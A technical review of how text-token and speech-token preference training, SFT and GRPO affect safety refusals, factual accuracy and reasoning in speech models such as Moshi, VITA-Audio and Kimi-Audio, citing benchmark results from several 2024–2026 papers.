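Preference pairs that contrast silence with a reply raised Moshi's safety average by 6.3 points, nearly as much as the final mix did. Pairs with content faults lowered it by 3.2 points, though they should have helped most if Moshi had become safer by learning from corrections of unsafe replies.

The fall came from XSTest, where the score dropped to 55.4%. The published test has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones, so a model that complied with everything would score 55.6%. The similar scores don't prove that Moshi had stopped refusing, since other mixtures of right and wrong answers give the same total, but the way the pairs were made makes it plausible. The judge marked down replies so defensive that they led to frequent refusals, and the rewriting instructions asked for cheerful, helpful answers. If few of the pairs concerned safety,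 they may have mainly trained Moshi to comply.

The silence pairs could have raised the score in at least two ways. The simpler is that they made Moshi answer. *Multi-Faceted Interactivity Alignment in Full-Duplex Speech Models* (2026) lists excessive silence among the known faults of models that, like Moshi, listen and speak at the same time. An unanswered question scores zero on a factual test, and a fragment of a reply may contain neither a clear refusal nor clear help.

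Moshi's scores can depend heavily on timing. *ASPIRin* (Hsiao, Lu et al., 2026) delayed the user's prompt by three seconds and changed nothing else. GPT-4o's average rating of Moshi's answers after an interruption rose from 0.77 to 3.89 out of 5. A change that only gets the model to respond at the right moment can therefore look like a large improvement in the quality of its answers.

The other possibility is that the silence pairs did teach refusal. Mistral Large 2 wrote the missing replies, and its replies to harmful requests were probably refusals. The loss then made the words of those refusals more likely than silence. In a content pair, by contrast, the two replies may share most of their words, because the preferred one is often a light edit of the other. There were also more than twice as many silence pairs as content pairs, and Wu and colleagues trained for one pass over each set,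 so the model trained more on silence pairs. A fair comparison would use equal numbers of each and separate the silences that followed harmful requests from the rest.

Some of the factual gain may come from longer replies, which have more chances to include the right name or date, rather than from better recall. Plain DPO, which does not divide by length, left reply length at 24.1 words and factual accuracy at 36.2%, both close to where they started. With $\beta$ raised to 2.0 in the length-normalised loss, replies reached 34.5 words and accuracy 38.2%. The chosen setting gave 51.4 words and 39.2%.

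Safety follows length much less closely, and making Moshi talk more is neither necessary nor sufficient for a better safety score. Plain DPO raised the safety average by 4.5 points to 75.4%, compared with a 6.9-point gain for the final model, while lengthening replies by only three words. The run with $\beta$ at 2.0 gave shorter replies than the chosen setting but had a higher safety average, at 79.3%. SimPO, another preference method, doubled the reply length to 41.9 words but scored 60.4% on XSTest, slightly below the starting model.

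Moshi's 8.6-point gain on XSTest is also ambiguous, because the score rises both when the model refuses more unsafe requests and when it complies with more safe ones. The whole gain could have come from answering harmless questions that Moshi had previously dodged, and Wu and colleagues report only the combined accuracy. ALERT is less open to this problem, since its score improved in 31 of 32 categories, with the largest relative gain, 24%, for kidnapping. But a reply can avoid toxic content by changing the subject, and a model that had only become more coherent would also be expected to improve across many categories.

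The burglary conversation shows that the trained model can refuse aloud. On average, training on text tokens made spoken replies score better on safety, but refusals account for an unknown part of that improvement, so the averages don't establish that refusal transfers from text to speech. Separate refusal rates for the safe and unsafe prompts in XSTest would largely settle whether it does.

Later experiments with Moshi also suggest that training for timing affects the content of replies. Hsiao and colleagues applied GRPO to Moshi's text tokens, rewarding the model only for replying promptly and not interrupting. The average rating of the content fell from 3.89 to 3.25, and some replies became strings of repeated filler. When they applied the reward only to the choice between padding and any word, the rating was 3.73. In *moshika rl seamless*, Ohashi, Zeghidour and colleagues (2026) describe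 a version of Moshi trained by reinforcement learning to converse more smoothly, and warn that the conversational style of the training data can also affect how safely the model behaves.

### A second voice

Collecting preference data is expensive, so Wu and colleagues tested whether the same preference pairs would work for a second Moshi checkpoint with a slightly different voice. Its safety average rose from 66.2% to 77.2%, a larger gain than with the first voice. Its factual accuracy rose only from 37.2% to 38.2%, and its reply length increased from 19.3 words to 91.3. In early experiments with a very different voice, the training could fail altogether.

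This is surprising because the loss covers only text tokens. Wu and colleagues point out that the speech tokens are still part of the model's context, and that this context was synthesised in the first checkpoint's voice. The second checkpoint was therefore learning which words to write from a context in which its own turns were in a different voice. Text-token training thus depends on the speech in the training data.

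They also checked whether the speech still matched the text by comparing the text stream with a speech recogniser's transcript of the audio, using the conversations from their human evaluation.

| Checkpoint | Word error rate before (%) | Word error rate after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First voice | 5.70 | 4.89 |
| Second voice | 3.78 | 5.88 |

In both cases the voice still followed the text closely, and some of the remaining errors will be the speech recogniser's. This favours the simpler explanation for Moshi's spoken refusals, that training changed the text stream and the voice read it out. It doesn't rule out a direct change in how the shared layers shape the speech tokens. After the run on content faults alone, Moshi sometimes coped badly with silence from the user and produced noisy sounds, which hints at such a change even though no speech tokens contributed to the loss.

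In other models, speech may not match the text as closely. *Reducing the Output-Mode Gap in Speech Language Models via Joint-Output On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports experiments in which a teacher model supplied the training signal for Step-Audio 2's text. The full method limits that signal to the text vocabulary and adds a separate term to keep predictions of other tokens stable. It raised the accuracy of spoken answers to mathematics questions from 28.67% to 36.16%. Removing either the limit or the added term changed the accuracy of the text stream by less than two points but made the spoken answers substantially less accurate.

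### Human ratings by conversation length

The automatic tests use single questions. To test the trained model in conversation, Wu and colleagues recorded four hours of dialogue with each version of the first voice. The speakers followed assigned topics, some of them unsafe, and could press the model to comply if it refused. The trained model ran with a padding multiplier of 2, chosen after trial conversations, apparently to make it less talkative. Its behaviour in these conversations therefore reflects the decoding settings as well as the training.

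Annotators then read the transcripts and rated each conversation for coherence and flow, for engagement, and for relevance and helpfulness. The analysis used 99 conversations per model, grouped by length (about 30, 90 or 120 seconds).

In the 30-second conversations, the trained model was rated higher on engagement, coherence and relevance. In the longer ones, it was still rated higher on engagement, but the results for coherence and relevance were mixed. Wu and colleagues attribute the mixed results to their training pairs, which mostly correct the first bad reply in a conversation and so contain little context. The annotators also marked unsafe sentences as they read, but the published results include only the ratings for whole conversations, so readers can't tell whether the model kept refusing when users pressed it.

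### How far the result reaches

All of these measurements come from two checkpoints of one model family. Moshi's text affects its speech unusually directly, so the result may not extend to a model like MOSS-Speech, which has no text stream. Wu and colleagues say their method could extend to other designs, but they did not test it on any.

The evaluation of Moshi covered only speech-to-speech use. It did not test written answers without speech or score the text stream separately. The results show that spoken answers changed after preference training, but they can't be used to calculate how much of an improvement in writing carries over to speech.

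## Preference training on speech tokens and its effect on written answers

Preference training on Moshi's text tokens improved its accuracy and safety, but the gains disappeared when Wu and colleagues extended the loss to its speech tokens. They graded only its spoken answers. In *WavAlign*, Chen and colleagues made a similar comparison on VITA-Audio and Kimi-Audio and graded the written answers. Adding speech tokens to the loss made VITA-Audio's written answers much worse with DPO but made little difference with GRPO.

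Chen and colleagues did not train either model on speech tokens alone, so the effect of the speech tokens has to be calculated by subtracting the score after text-token training from the score after full-token training.

### Small random changes over many tokens

Take an invented answer that lasts ten seconds and has 33 text tokens and 500 speech tokens. Suppose preference training makes its wording more likely in a consistent way, adding 0.1 to the log-probability of every text token. The text gains 3.3 in total. Suppose also that the speech tokens learn nothing useful, so that the log-probability of each one moves up or down by 0.2 at random. These changes partly cancel, but the typical size of a sum of $n$ independent changes still grows with $\sqrt{n}$:

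$$
0.2\times\sqrt{500}\approx 4.5
$$

The random total is typically larger in magnitude than the text's gain. In about 23% of such answers, it would be negative and outweigh the gain, so a loss that depends only on the sum of the two would treat the answer as if training had made it less likely.

In real speech, the nearby sound largely determines the next token, so the tokens are not independent. If each block of ten neighbouring tokens moved together, the 50 blocks would each change by 2, and the typical total would rise to about 14.

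A lower token rate reduces the problem. VITA-Audio uses 12.5 speech tokens a second, so ten seconds of speech would give 125 tokens and a typical random total of 2.2, less than the text's 3.3. Averaging over many answers also helps, because over 100 answers the consistent gains add up to 330, while the random changes reach only about 45. Random changes therefore do most harm when each update uses few answers, as in Chen and colleagues' GRPO training, which used a batch size of 1 and four sampled answers per prompt.

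### Text and speech gradients

A gradient lists how much each weight should change to lower the loss. Chen and colleagues computed one gradient from the text tokens, $g_T$, and another from the speech tokens, $g_S$, during SFT, DPO and GRPO. They compared the gradients' lengths and measured the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, −1 when they point in opposite directions and 0 when they are unrelated. The average cosine was close to zero, with a wide spread. In preference training, the text gradient was also much longer than the speech gradient.

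The cosine bears directly on whether training carries over. If a small training step with learning rate $\eta$ follows only the speech gradient, the text loss changes by approximately

$$
\Delta \mathcal{L}_T \approx -\eta\,\lVert g_T\rVert\,\lVert g_S\rVert\cos(g_T,g_S)
$$

The cosine averages zero, so learning from speech tokens neither helps nor harms the text on average. But the cosine varies widely, so individual steps can do either.

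This is consistent with the finding that Moshi's speech changed after text-token training. Where the voice reads out the text stream, the gradient from the speech tokens has little to do with refusing, so one would expect unrelated gradients.

The gradient lengths fit less well with the invented example, in which speech overwhelms text. Chen and colleagues argue that the strong text updates and the weak, noisy speech updates together disturb the model's rhythm and tone of voice. That would explain bad speech, but it doesn't obviously explain why the written answers would get worse.

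### Judges rank meaning better than sound

Preference training also depends on the person or system that judges which answer is better. To check their automatic judges, Chen and colleagues sampled about eight spoken answers to each of 40 prompts per model. People rated the meaning from a transcript alone and the sound from the audio alone, both from 1 to 5. Five audio-capable models rated the same answers.

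The figures below are rank correlations between a judge's ordering of the answers to a prompt and the human raters' ordering, averaged over prompts. Identical orderings score 1, and a random ordering would score about 0.

| Judge | VITA-Audio, meaning | VITA-Audio, sound | Kimi-Audio, meaning | Kimi-Audio, sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.699 | 0.294 | 0.700 | 0.505 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.623 | 0.201 | 0.573 | 0.230 |
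| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.500 | 0.092 | 0.539 | 0.234 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.499 | 0.145 | 0.583 | 0.289 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 0.383 | 0.098 | 0.455 | 0.195 |

Every judge did worse on sound than on meaning. Gemini-2.5-Pro, which supplied the rewards for GRPO, could barely distinguish VITA-Audio's better-sounding answers from its worse-sounding ones, partly because the answers sounded much alike. Human ratings of their sound had an average variance of 0.39 within a prompt, compared with 1.07 for meaning.

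The choice of judge also mattered. Gemini-3-Flash ranked Kimi-Audio's answers by sound about as well as Gemini-2.5-Pro ranked VITA-Audio's by meaning. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a better audio judge might have changed their observations and final results.

A judge that hears the answer may still rely on its words. In *ParaS2S*, Yang, Tu and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's gpt-audio rate how well a reply suited the user's tone, age or gender, and found that it often guessed the tone from what the speaker said. Its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.618. Yang and colleagues then used tools to transcribe the speech and describe the voice, and had a text model score the results. The correlation rose to 0.723, or to 0.776 when the text model also received the correct labels for the user's voice. These correlations cover answers to many prompts at once, which is an easier test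 than ranking answers to one prompt.

### The results on VITA-Audio and Kimi-Audio

Chen and colleagues trained both models on a mixture of 13,510 prompts covering mathematics, science questions, conversation and expressive speech. They tested the models on spoken questions and graded the text answers with the standard procedures of OpenAudioBench and VoiceBench. They used a third benchmark, VStyle, to grade the speech itself on aspects such as tone, role play and empathy.

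The reasoning column below averages four VoiceBench sets that test knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. The refusal column gives the share of harmful requests refused in AdvBench, which is part of VoiceBench. The hybrid method combines SFT with text-token GRPO.

| Model and training | OpenAudioBench average (%) | VoiceBench reasoning (%) | AdvBench refusals (%) | VStyle average (speech) |
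|---|---|---|---|---|
| **VITA-Audio**, starting model | 55.0 | 51.9 | 94.1 | 2.55 |
| SFT | 50.7 | 50.0 | 99.2 | 2.59 |
| Full-token DPO | 35.1 | 48.3 | 65.0 | 1.22 |
| Text-token DPO | 54.4 | 52.1 | 71.3 | 2.56 |
| Full-token GRPO | 55.4 | 52.0 | 96.3 | 2.43 |
| Text-token GRPO | 56.2 | 53.1 | 96.3 | 2.56 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 47.4 | 48.8 | 98.8 | – |
| Hybrid | 57.6 | 55.2 | 97.1 | 2.91 |
| **Kimi-Audio**, starting model | 69.1 | 67.8 | 100.0 | 2.56 |
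| SFT | 64.9 | 65.9 | 100.0 | 2.71 |
| Full-token DPO | 61.8 | 62.4 | 88.5 | 1.70 |
| Full-token GRPO | 69.2 | 69.0 | 100.0 | 2.65 |
| Hybrid | 70.8 | 72.2 | 99.5 | 2.90 |

Full-token DPO was the worst method for both models on almost every measure. On VITA-Audio, which was also trained with text-token DPO, the speech tokens account for nearly all of the drop in OpenAudioBench scores. Text-token DPO lowered the average by 0.6 points and full-token DPO lowered it by 19.9.

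The size of that drop depends heavily on the benchmark. VITA-Audio's reasoning score on VoiceBench fell by only 3.5 points. OpenAudioBench and VoiceBench both include a set of open-ended instructions named after Alpaca. Full-token DPO cut the score on OpenAudioBench's version from 60.6 to 20.1, while the score on VoiceBench's version went from 3.83 to 3.60 out of 5. If the model had simply lost knowledge, it should have done badly on both.

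The broken speech may have made the written answers worse. After full-token DPO, VITA-Audio's empathy score on VStyle fell from 4.01 to 1.05, so its speech had clearly broken down. Because the model interleaves text and speech, any text it wrote while speaking would have followed broken speech. If Chen and colleagues used OpenAudioBench's speech-to-speech setting but let the model answer VoiceBench in text alone, this would explain the difference between the benchmark results. Testing the same checkpoint on the same questions with speech output on and off would show whether this explanation is right.

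Kimi-Audio's scores fell by 7.3 points on OpenAudioBench and 5.4 on VoiceBench reasoning. Kimi-Audio had no text-token DPO run for comparison, so it is unclear how much of each drop came from using speech tokens and how much from DPO itself.

With GRPO, the choice of tokens mattered far less. On VITA-Audio, including the speech tokens lowered scores by 0.8 points on OpenAudioBench and 1.1 on VoiceBench reasoning, and the refusal rate was 96.3% either way. Differences this small could easily come from chance in a single training run.

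### Why refusals fell without speech tokens in the loss

Refusals follow a different pattern from knowledge. Text-token DPO alone cut VITA-Audio's refusal rate by 22.8 points, and including the speech tokens cut it by a further 6.3, so most of the fall happened without any preference signal on the speech tokens. AdvBench as first published has 520 requests, so a gap of 6.3 points is only slightly more than chance could produce.

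The most likely cause is the preference data. For each prompt, Chen and colleagues sampled eight spoken answers and had a judge score each one for meaning and for sound. They averaged the two scores, marked the best answer as preferred and the worst as rejected, and kept the pair if the averages differed by at least 0.5. Suppose one answer scores 3 for meaning and 5 for sound, and another scores 4 and 3. The averages are 4.0 and 3.5, so the first answer is preferred despite its worse content. Text-token DPO then trains the model to write that answer's words, although it was preferred because of its sound.

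This would add noise to the text training, but noise alone is no reason to expect fewer refusals. The scoring criteria might reduce refusals, because the instructions for judging meaning cover accuracy, completeness, clarity and evasiveness but don't mention harm. A judge that followed them literally would mark down a refusal and reward detailed help, even help with a crime, unless its own safety training led it to do otherwise.

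The data also gave the model few chances to learn when to decline. Of the 13,510 prompts, 31 came from the safety dataset PKUSafe and 43 from a set called "unsafety_question", together about 0.5%. Nearly every pair could therefore teach the model that a fuller answer is better. Text-token DPO raised VITA-Audio's score for following precise instructions from 26.2 to 32.8, which suggests that the model had become more likely to do as it was told. The preference pairs that corrected the content of Moshi's replies had a similar effect on its XSTest score.

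DPO can also weaken refusals when every pair is meant to strengthen them. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) reports that, in text-only models, training on refusal data cut the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4% and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. For more than 70% of the prompts, both the preferred and the rejected answer were refusals. DPO lowers the probability of the rejected refusal, and because the preferred one is so similar, its probability falls too, a side effect called likelihood displacement. In a simpler experiment with "No" as the preferred answer and "Never" as the rejected one, the lost probability went to "Yes".

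VITA-Audio's pairs may have had the same problem. The starting model refused 94.1% of AdvBench requests. If it refused the 74 harmful training prompts at that rate, all eight of its answers would be refusals for at least 61% of those prompts, so their pairs would each consist of two refusals. But such pairs make up at most a few dozen among thousands. Displacement could explain a drop of 23 points only if its effect spread well beyond the prompts that caused it, so the general push towards fuller answers seems the better explanation. Training once without the 74 prompts, and once with several thousand more harmful prompts, would help show which explanation is right.

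Some of the drop may also come from the scoring, since VoiceBench detects refusals by matching set phrases. A model would lose points if it refused in other words or if its text became garbled, as may have happened after full-token DPO.

### Fresh samples and fixed pairs

On the same model, training on text tokens raised refusals slightly with GRPO but lowered them sharply with DPO. How the training uses its answers seems to matter at least as much as which tokens the loss covers.

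DPO trains on fixed pairs of answers from the starting model. It keeps pushing the two answers apart even after the model has changed so much that it would no longer give either. If both answers are refusals, DPO still trains the model to prefer one. GRPO samples new answers during training. When all four answers to a harmful request are refusals with the same score, none is better than average, so GRPO doesn't push the model toward or away from any of them. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fresh samples, because the two methods also used different scores, with GRPO using a single rating of the spoken reply.

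*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning on fresh samples with SFT, in language models and in models that control robots. At the same level of success on a new task, reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's earlier abilities. Forgetting depended on how far the trained model's answers to the new task had moved from the original model's, as measured by KL divergence, a standard way to quantify the difference between two probability distributions. Many different changes to a model can solve a task, and learning from the model's own samples tends to find one that keeps it close to where it started. VITA-Audio's results fit this account, since its OpenAudioBench score fell 4.3 points with SFT and rose 1.2 with text-token GRPO. However, *RL's Razor* compared reinforcement learning with SFT, so its results don't show how DPO should rank.

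Full-token GRPO has also worked on Kimi-Audio in another setting. Yang and colleagues wanted the model to respond to how a user speaks, for instance by consoling someone who sounds upset while using neutral words. They first trained it on examples (SFT), then applied GRPO to text and audio tokens together, rewarding both the content and the style of the spoken reply. Its average score on their 5-point benchmark rose from 3.96 after SFT to 4.38 after GRPO, and listeners who took no part in designing the scoring also preferred the result.

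The effect on text depended on the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Kimi-Audio largely kept its VoiceBench scores with a penalty weight of 0.2, but they dropped significantly without the penalty. Yang and colleagues also used 32 prompts and eight answers to each, or 256 scored answers per update, so random changes in the speech had far more chance to average out than with four. Their benchmark score rose with the number of prompts per update and fell when they sampled fewer than eight answers to each. Preference training on speech tokens can achieve its aim without ruining the text, but their experiment doesn't show any benefit to written answers.

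### More refusals and worse reasoning after SFT

SFT can make a voice model refuse more harmful requests while weakening its reasoning. After SFT, VITA-Audio refused 99.2% of AdvBench requests, up from 94.1%, but did worse on all five parts of OpenAudioBench. Kimi-Audio refused every AdvBench request both before and after SFT, while its OpenAudioBench average fell from 69.1 to 64.9.

Chen and colleagues attribute the loss to the breadth of the data. A fairly small set of examples had to cover many unrelated skills, and they suspect that the resulting updates interfered with one another and overwrote reasoning that the backbone had learned earlier. Refusal may be easier to learn from examples because one short reply fits almost any harmful request, and models readily copy such replies during SFT. When Yang and colleagues trained Kimi-Audio on examples for more than ten passes, it began giving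 short replies like those in the training data, even to users who asked for detail. A model that has learned a stock refusal will also match a list of stock phrases more often, so part of VITA-Audio's five-point gain may be a change in wording. AdvBench contains no harmless requests, so the score can't show whether the model had begun to refuse those too.

Running GRPO after SFT did not bring the reasoning back. VITA-Audio's OpenAudioBench average after both stages was 47.4, lower than after either method alone.

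### Combining SFT with text-token GRPO

Chen and colleagues' own method runs SFT and GRPO at the same time. The SFT loss covers all tokens and is there mainly to keep the voice stable, while the GRPO loss covers only the text:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{hybrid}}=(1-\lambda_t)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}+\lambda_t\,\mathcal{L}^{(T)}_{\text{GRPO}}
$$

The weight $\lambda_t$ changes at every training step $t$, according to the scores $R_t$ that the judge gives to the sampled answers:

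$$
\lambda^{\text{raw}}_t=0.8\times\sigma\left(k\left(\max R_t-3\right)\right)\times\min\left(\frac{\operatorname{Var}(R_t)}{4},\,1\right)
$$

The middle factor is large when at least one answer scores above 3, the midpoint of the 1-to-5 scale, and $k$ controls how sharply it rises. The last factor increases with the variance of the scores, which can be at most 4 on this scale. GRPO therefore gets more weight when at least one answer is good and the answers differ clearly in quality.

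Suppose four answers score 2, 3, 4 and 5, with $k=1$ for illustration. The variance is 1.25, the middle factor is 0.88 and the last factor is 0.31, so the raw weight is 0.22. If all four answers score 4, the variance and raw weight are both zero. For a harmful request that the model already refuses every time, the training signal therefore comes from the SFT example alone. The cap of 0.8 means that SFT always keeps at least a fifth of the total weight.

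To avoid sudden jumps, the method sets each step's weight, $\lambda_t$, to 90% of the previous weight plus 10% of the raw one. During training, $\lambda_t$ started at about 0.1 to 0.2 and settled between 0.35 and 0.55. Weights that high require scores that split sharply within a group. The training data could well have produced such scores, since much of it consists of mathematics and science questions with right and wrong answers.

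The hybrid had the best average scores in the table for both models, in text and in speech. In a blind comparison on 80 items, listeners preferred the trained VITA-Audio 68.8% of the time and the starting model 17.5% of the time. Refusals changed little, rising by three points on VITA-Audio and falling by half a point on Kimi-Audio.

When Chen and colleagues extended the GRPO loss to the speech tokens in VITA-Audio, the reasoning score fell from 55.2 to 48.8 and the VStyle average from 2.92 to 2.50. With equal fixed weights instead of the gate, the same change lowered reasoning from 52.6 to 48.7. These drops are larger than the one under GRPO alone, which was about a point. Chen and colleagues attribute them to noisy speech updates, but that doesn't explain why the drop grew when they added SFT, which should steady the speech.

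The hybrid's advantage over plain text-token GRPO on VITA-Audio depends on the smoothing, which needs tuning. Without smoothing, the hybrid scored 53.2 on reasoning and 2.53 on VStyle, almost exactly the same as text-token GRPO. With too much smoothing, where each step kept 99% of the previous weight, the reasoning score fell to 51.0. Sampling eight answers instead of four raised the reasoning score to 57.2 and left the speech score about the same. Kimi-Audio had no text-token run for comparison.

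### When speech tokens carry the meaning

*Step-Audio-AQAA* removed speech tokens from the DPO loss because training on them may have partly damaged the model's ability to generate speech. Another experiment in the paper suggests there was little to gain from including them, because the content of this model's answers depends almost entirely on the text. GPT-4o scored answers from versions of the model trained with different arrangements of text and speech. The version that alternated ten text tokens with fifteen speech tokens scored 0.65 for relevance and 0.67 for factuality, while the version that produced only speech tokens scored 0.05 and 0.03.

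A preference signal can do harm whenever it is applied to tokens that don't control what the reward measures, even if they aren't speech tokens. When Hsiao and colleagues applied their timing reward to Moshi's choice of words, about 11.7% of the two-word sequences in its replies were repeats, compared with 5.4% when they applied it only to the choice between speaking and staying silent.

A speech model can learn from preferences about meaning even when it produces no text. In *Align-SLM*, Lin, Shivakumar and colleagues (2024) used TWIST, a model that takes the start of a spoken passage and continues it in speech without producing text. TWIST started from a text model's weights, but its developers then trained it to predict only speech tokens. Lin and colleagues sampled several continuations of each passage, transcribed them with a speech recogniser and had the text model Mistral 7B rate each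 transcript from 1 to 5. In the first round, continuations that scored at least 3 could be used as preferred answers, and those that scored 1 or repeated themselves too much could be used as rejected answers. They then used DPO to train the model on the speech tokens of these continuations.

One test plays the model a short story and checks whether it assigns a higher probability to the true ending than to one taken from another story. The seven-billion-parameter version of TWIST scored 75.4% before preference training, 83.8% after one round, and 86.8% after a second round with stricter thresholds and more data. People rated the meaningfulness of its continuations at 3.73 out of 5, up from 3.48. An automatic measure of audio quality held steady or improved slightly, so the model had not learned to get higher scores from the judge by distorting its audio.

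The gain came from training on preferences rather than from training longer. On a smaller version of TWIST, further next-token training on the same data raised the story score from 69.7% to 70.7%, while DPO raised it to 74.2%. The gain also depended on how Lin and colleagues chose the preference pairs. When they chose pairs by how predictable each transcript was according to a language model, the continuations became more predictable but the story score fell to 67.7%.

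Several features of *Align-SLM* help explain why DPO on speech tokens worked there and failed in VITA-Audio. The judge read transcripts, so the preference concerned only the words. TWIST's tokens mainly record linguistic content, and its tokeniser merges identical neighbours, so random changes have fewer tokens to affect. Most importantly, the words in TWIST's speech depend on its speech tokens, while in VITA-Audio they depend on the text. TWIST cannot write, so *Align-SLM* does not show whether a preference learned in speech would change a written answer. MOSS-Speech would be a natural model on which to repeat the experiment, because it speaks without a text stream but can also write.

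## How speech training wears down the backbone's reasoning

A voice model may lose some of its backbone's ability while learning to handle speech, before preference training begins. If a model answers spoken questions badly, it may have forgotten some of what the backbone learned from text, in which case it also does worse on written questions. Or it may answer written questions as well as before but fail to extract the same meaning from speech, which shows up as an input gap.

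Researchers can tell the two apart by testing the voice model on both written and spoken questions, and its original backbone on the written ones.

### Forgetting and the input gap

Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Understanding the Modality Gap*, using eight models they trained themselves. They started from four text models, two from the Qwen2.5 family (1.5 and 7 billion parameters) and two from Llama 3 (3 and 8 billion). A speech recogniser's encoder and a small adapter fed speech into the backbone, which answered in text. The training data contained 637,283 single-turn exchanges, with 1,604 hours of synthesised spoken questions. They trained each backbone twice, once with full fine-tuning, which updates all its weights, and once with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them.

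On five sets of questions from VoiceBench, the trained models scored on average 25 points lower on speech than their backbones did on text. Forgetting accounted for 8.79 points and the input gap for 16.46, so Xiang and colleagues conclude that poor alignment between speech and text is the main problem. In their detailed scores, whether alignment is the main problem depends on the training method.

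| Training | Original backbone (%) | Written questions after training (%) | Spoken questions after training (%) | Forgetting (points) | Input gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 69.3 | 55.2 | 44.1 | 14.1 | 11.0 |
| LoRA | 69.3 | 65.9 | 44.0 | 3.4 | 21.9 |
| Average | 69.3 | 60.5 | 44.1 | 8.8 | 16.5 |

With full fine-tuning, forgetting was the larger loss. Models trained with LoRA kept most of the backbone's ability on written questions but did no better than fully fine-tuned models on spoken ones. Preserving the backbone's ability is therefore not enough to make a model reason well from speech. The backbone scores here match those of a cascade, whose transcription errors would lower the baseline, so the models may have forgotten slightly more than these scores suggest.

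IFEval, which tests whether answers follow instructions about matters such as format and length, accounted for more than half of the forgetting under full fine-tuning. The average IFEval score fell from 63.3% to 21.2%. Accuracy on a multiple-choice knowledge test fell less, from 58.3% to 46.4%, and refusals of written harmful requests rose slightly, from 98.0% to 99.4%. A model can evidently lose much of its backbone's ability and still refuse such requests. Some of the IFEval loss may reflect a change in style, because Xiang and colleagues had rewritten the training answers to sound conversational.

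Mishearing explains only some of the input gap. When asked aloud what language people speak in Brittany, one model answered about Britain. Another understood a spoken question about the biggest wasp but named the wrong species, although it answered the written question correctly. Xiang and colleagues picked the three speech vectors in each question that least resembled the matching text vectors, and rotated them to align with the text. For the LoRA version of the eight-billion-parameter Llama model, this raised accuracy on spoken factual questions from 45.8% to 49.2%, compared with 53.2% on written ones. For the fully fine-tuned version, it lowered accuracy from 36.5% to 32.9%, so misaligned vectors explain only part of the gap.

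Released models also differ in whether they lose more points on written questions, compared with their backbones, or in the further drop when the questions are spoken. *Cross-Modal Knowledge Distillation for Speech Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared several of them with their backbones on VoiceBench. LLaMA-Omni's overall score was 7 points below its backbone's on written questions, and it fell by another 37 points when the questions were spoken. MiniCPM lost 8 points on written questions and only 4 more on spoken ones.

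All eight of Xiang and colleagues' models produce only text. Models that also generate speech tokens from the same backbone seem to forget more. Cuervo, Seto and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs*, tested GLM-4-Voice on six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. It scored 20.1 points lower on speech than its backbone did on text, and forgetting made up 13.6 of those points, since the model also scored that much lower than its backbone on written questions. For Qwen2-Audio, which outputs only text, forgetting made up 2.2 of 17.8 points. *DeepOmni* (2025) similarly reports that models that generate speech and text in one network lost over 20% of their backbones' text performance on average, while models with a separate speech module lost little. The models in these comparisons also differ in training data, so the architecture may not be the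 only reason.

Cuervo and colleagues also measured the two losses directly from the model's predictions. Let $Q$ be the original backbone, $P_\theta$ the speech-trained model, $w$ a written passage and $c$ the same passage with some of it in speech. Forgetting $F$ and misalignment $M$ are then average KL divergences between predictions of the next text token:

$$
F=\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\left(Q(\cdot\mid w)\,\|\,P_\theta(\cdot\mid w)\right)\right],\qquad
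M=\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\left(P_\theta(\cdot\mid w)\,\|\,P_\theta(\cdot\mid c)\right)\right]
$$

They trained many versions of a three-billion-parameter model on audiobooks and conversational recordings. Misalignment closely predicted accuracy on spoken questions, and adding the amount of forgetting barely improved the prediction. This fits the finding that LoRA prevented most forgetting without raising scores on speech. Under ordinary next-token prediction, misalignment grew as the amount of speech data increased. Training on synthesised speech that covered a broader range of topics reduced misalignment, but it still grew with more data.

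A change in a benchmark score may reflect a change in format more than in reasoning. *Is Text All You Need?* (2026) describes a Qwen2.5-7B model whose accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 8.1% to 68.7% after speech training when grading required a particular answer format. Under flexible grading, it stayed at 69.5%. The model had learned the format from its training data, which included GSM8K. On written tests, it lost 4.2 points on MMLU, which measures general knowledge, and 10.9 on IFEval, which measures instruction following, so there too instruction following suffered more than knowledge.

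### Instruction following in Speech-IFEval

*Speech-IFEval* (Lu, Kuan and Lee, 2025) is a test that a model can do well on without understanding the speech. It pairs recordings with written tasks, such as transcribing the speech or naming the speaker's emotion, and adds a requirement about the form of the answer. The model might have to reply in capital letters, produce valid JSON (a structured data format), write two bullet points or reason step by step. The score measures how often the answer meets the requirement, whether or not its content is right.

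For comparison, they gave the same tasks to each model's original backbone. Specialised speech models supplied it with a transcript and labels for the speaker's emotion and gender.

| Speech-trained model | Original backbone | Backbone's score (%) | Score after speech training (%) | Relative change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTU-AS | Vicuna 7B | 64.7 | 29.2 | −54.9 |
| SALMONN | Vicuna 13B | 74.1 | 36.9 | −50.2 |
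| BLSP-emo | Qwen-7B-Chat | 73.3 | 60.2 | −17.9 |
| DiVA | Llama 3 8B | 92.5 | 76.1 | −17.7 |
| DeSTA2 | Llama 3 8B | 92.5 | 89.2 | −3.6 |

LTU-AS and SALMONN lost about half of their backbones' ability to follow such instructions, even though both used LoRA. Their training data paired speech with answers to specific tasks, and Lu and colleagues suspect that the models overfitted to the rigid form of those answers. The other three were trained on responses written by their own backbones, which kept the training answers close to what the backbones would have produced anyway. The content of the training answers therefore seems to matter, as well as the number of trainable weights.

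SALMONN's lost ability was recoverable. Lu and colleagues reduced the strength of its LoRA matrices to an eighth of the original setting, without retraining, and its score rose from 36.9% to 68.1%, close to the backbone's 74.1%. But its word error rate in transcription rose from 2.6% to 11.1%, and its accuracy at identifying a speaker's gender fell from 72.5% to 1.5%. The LoRA matrices had overridden the old behaviour without erasing it, and the model's new speech skills depended on them.

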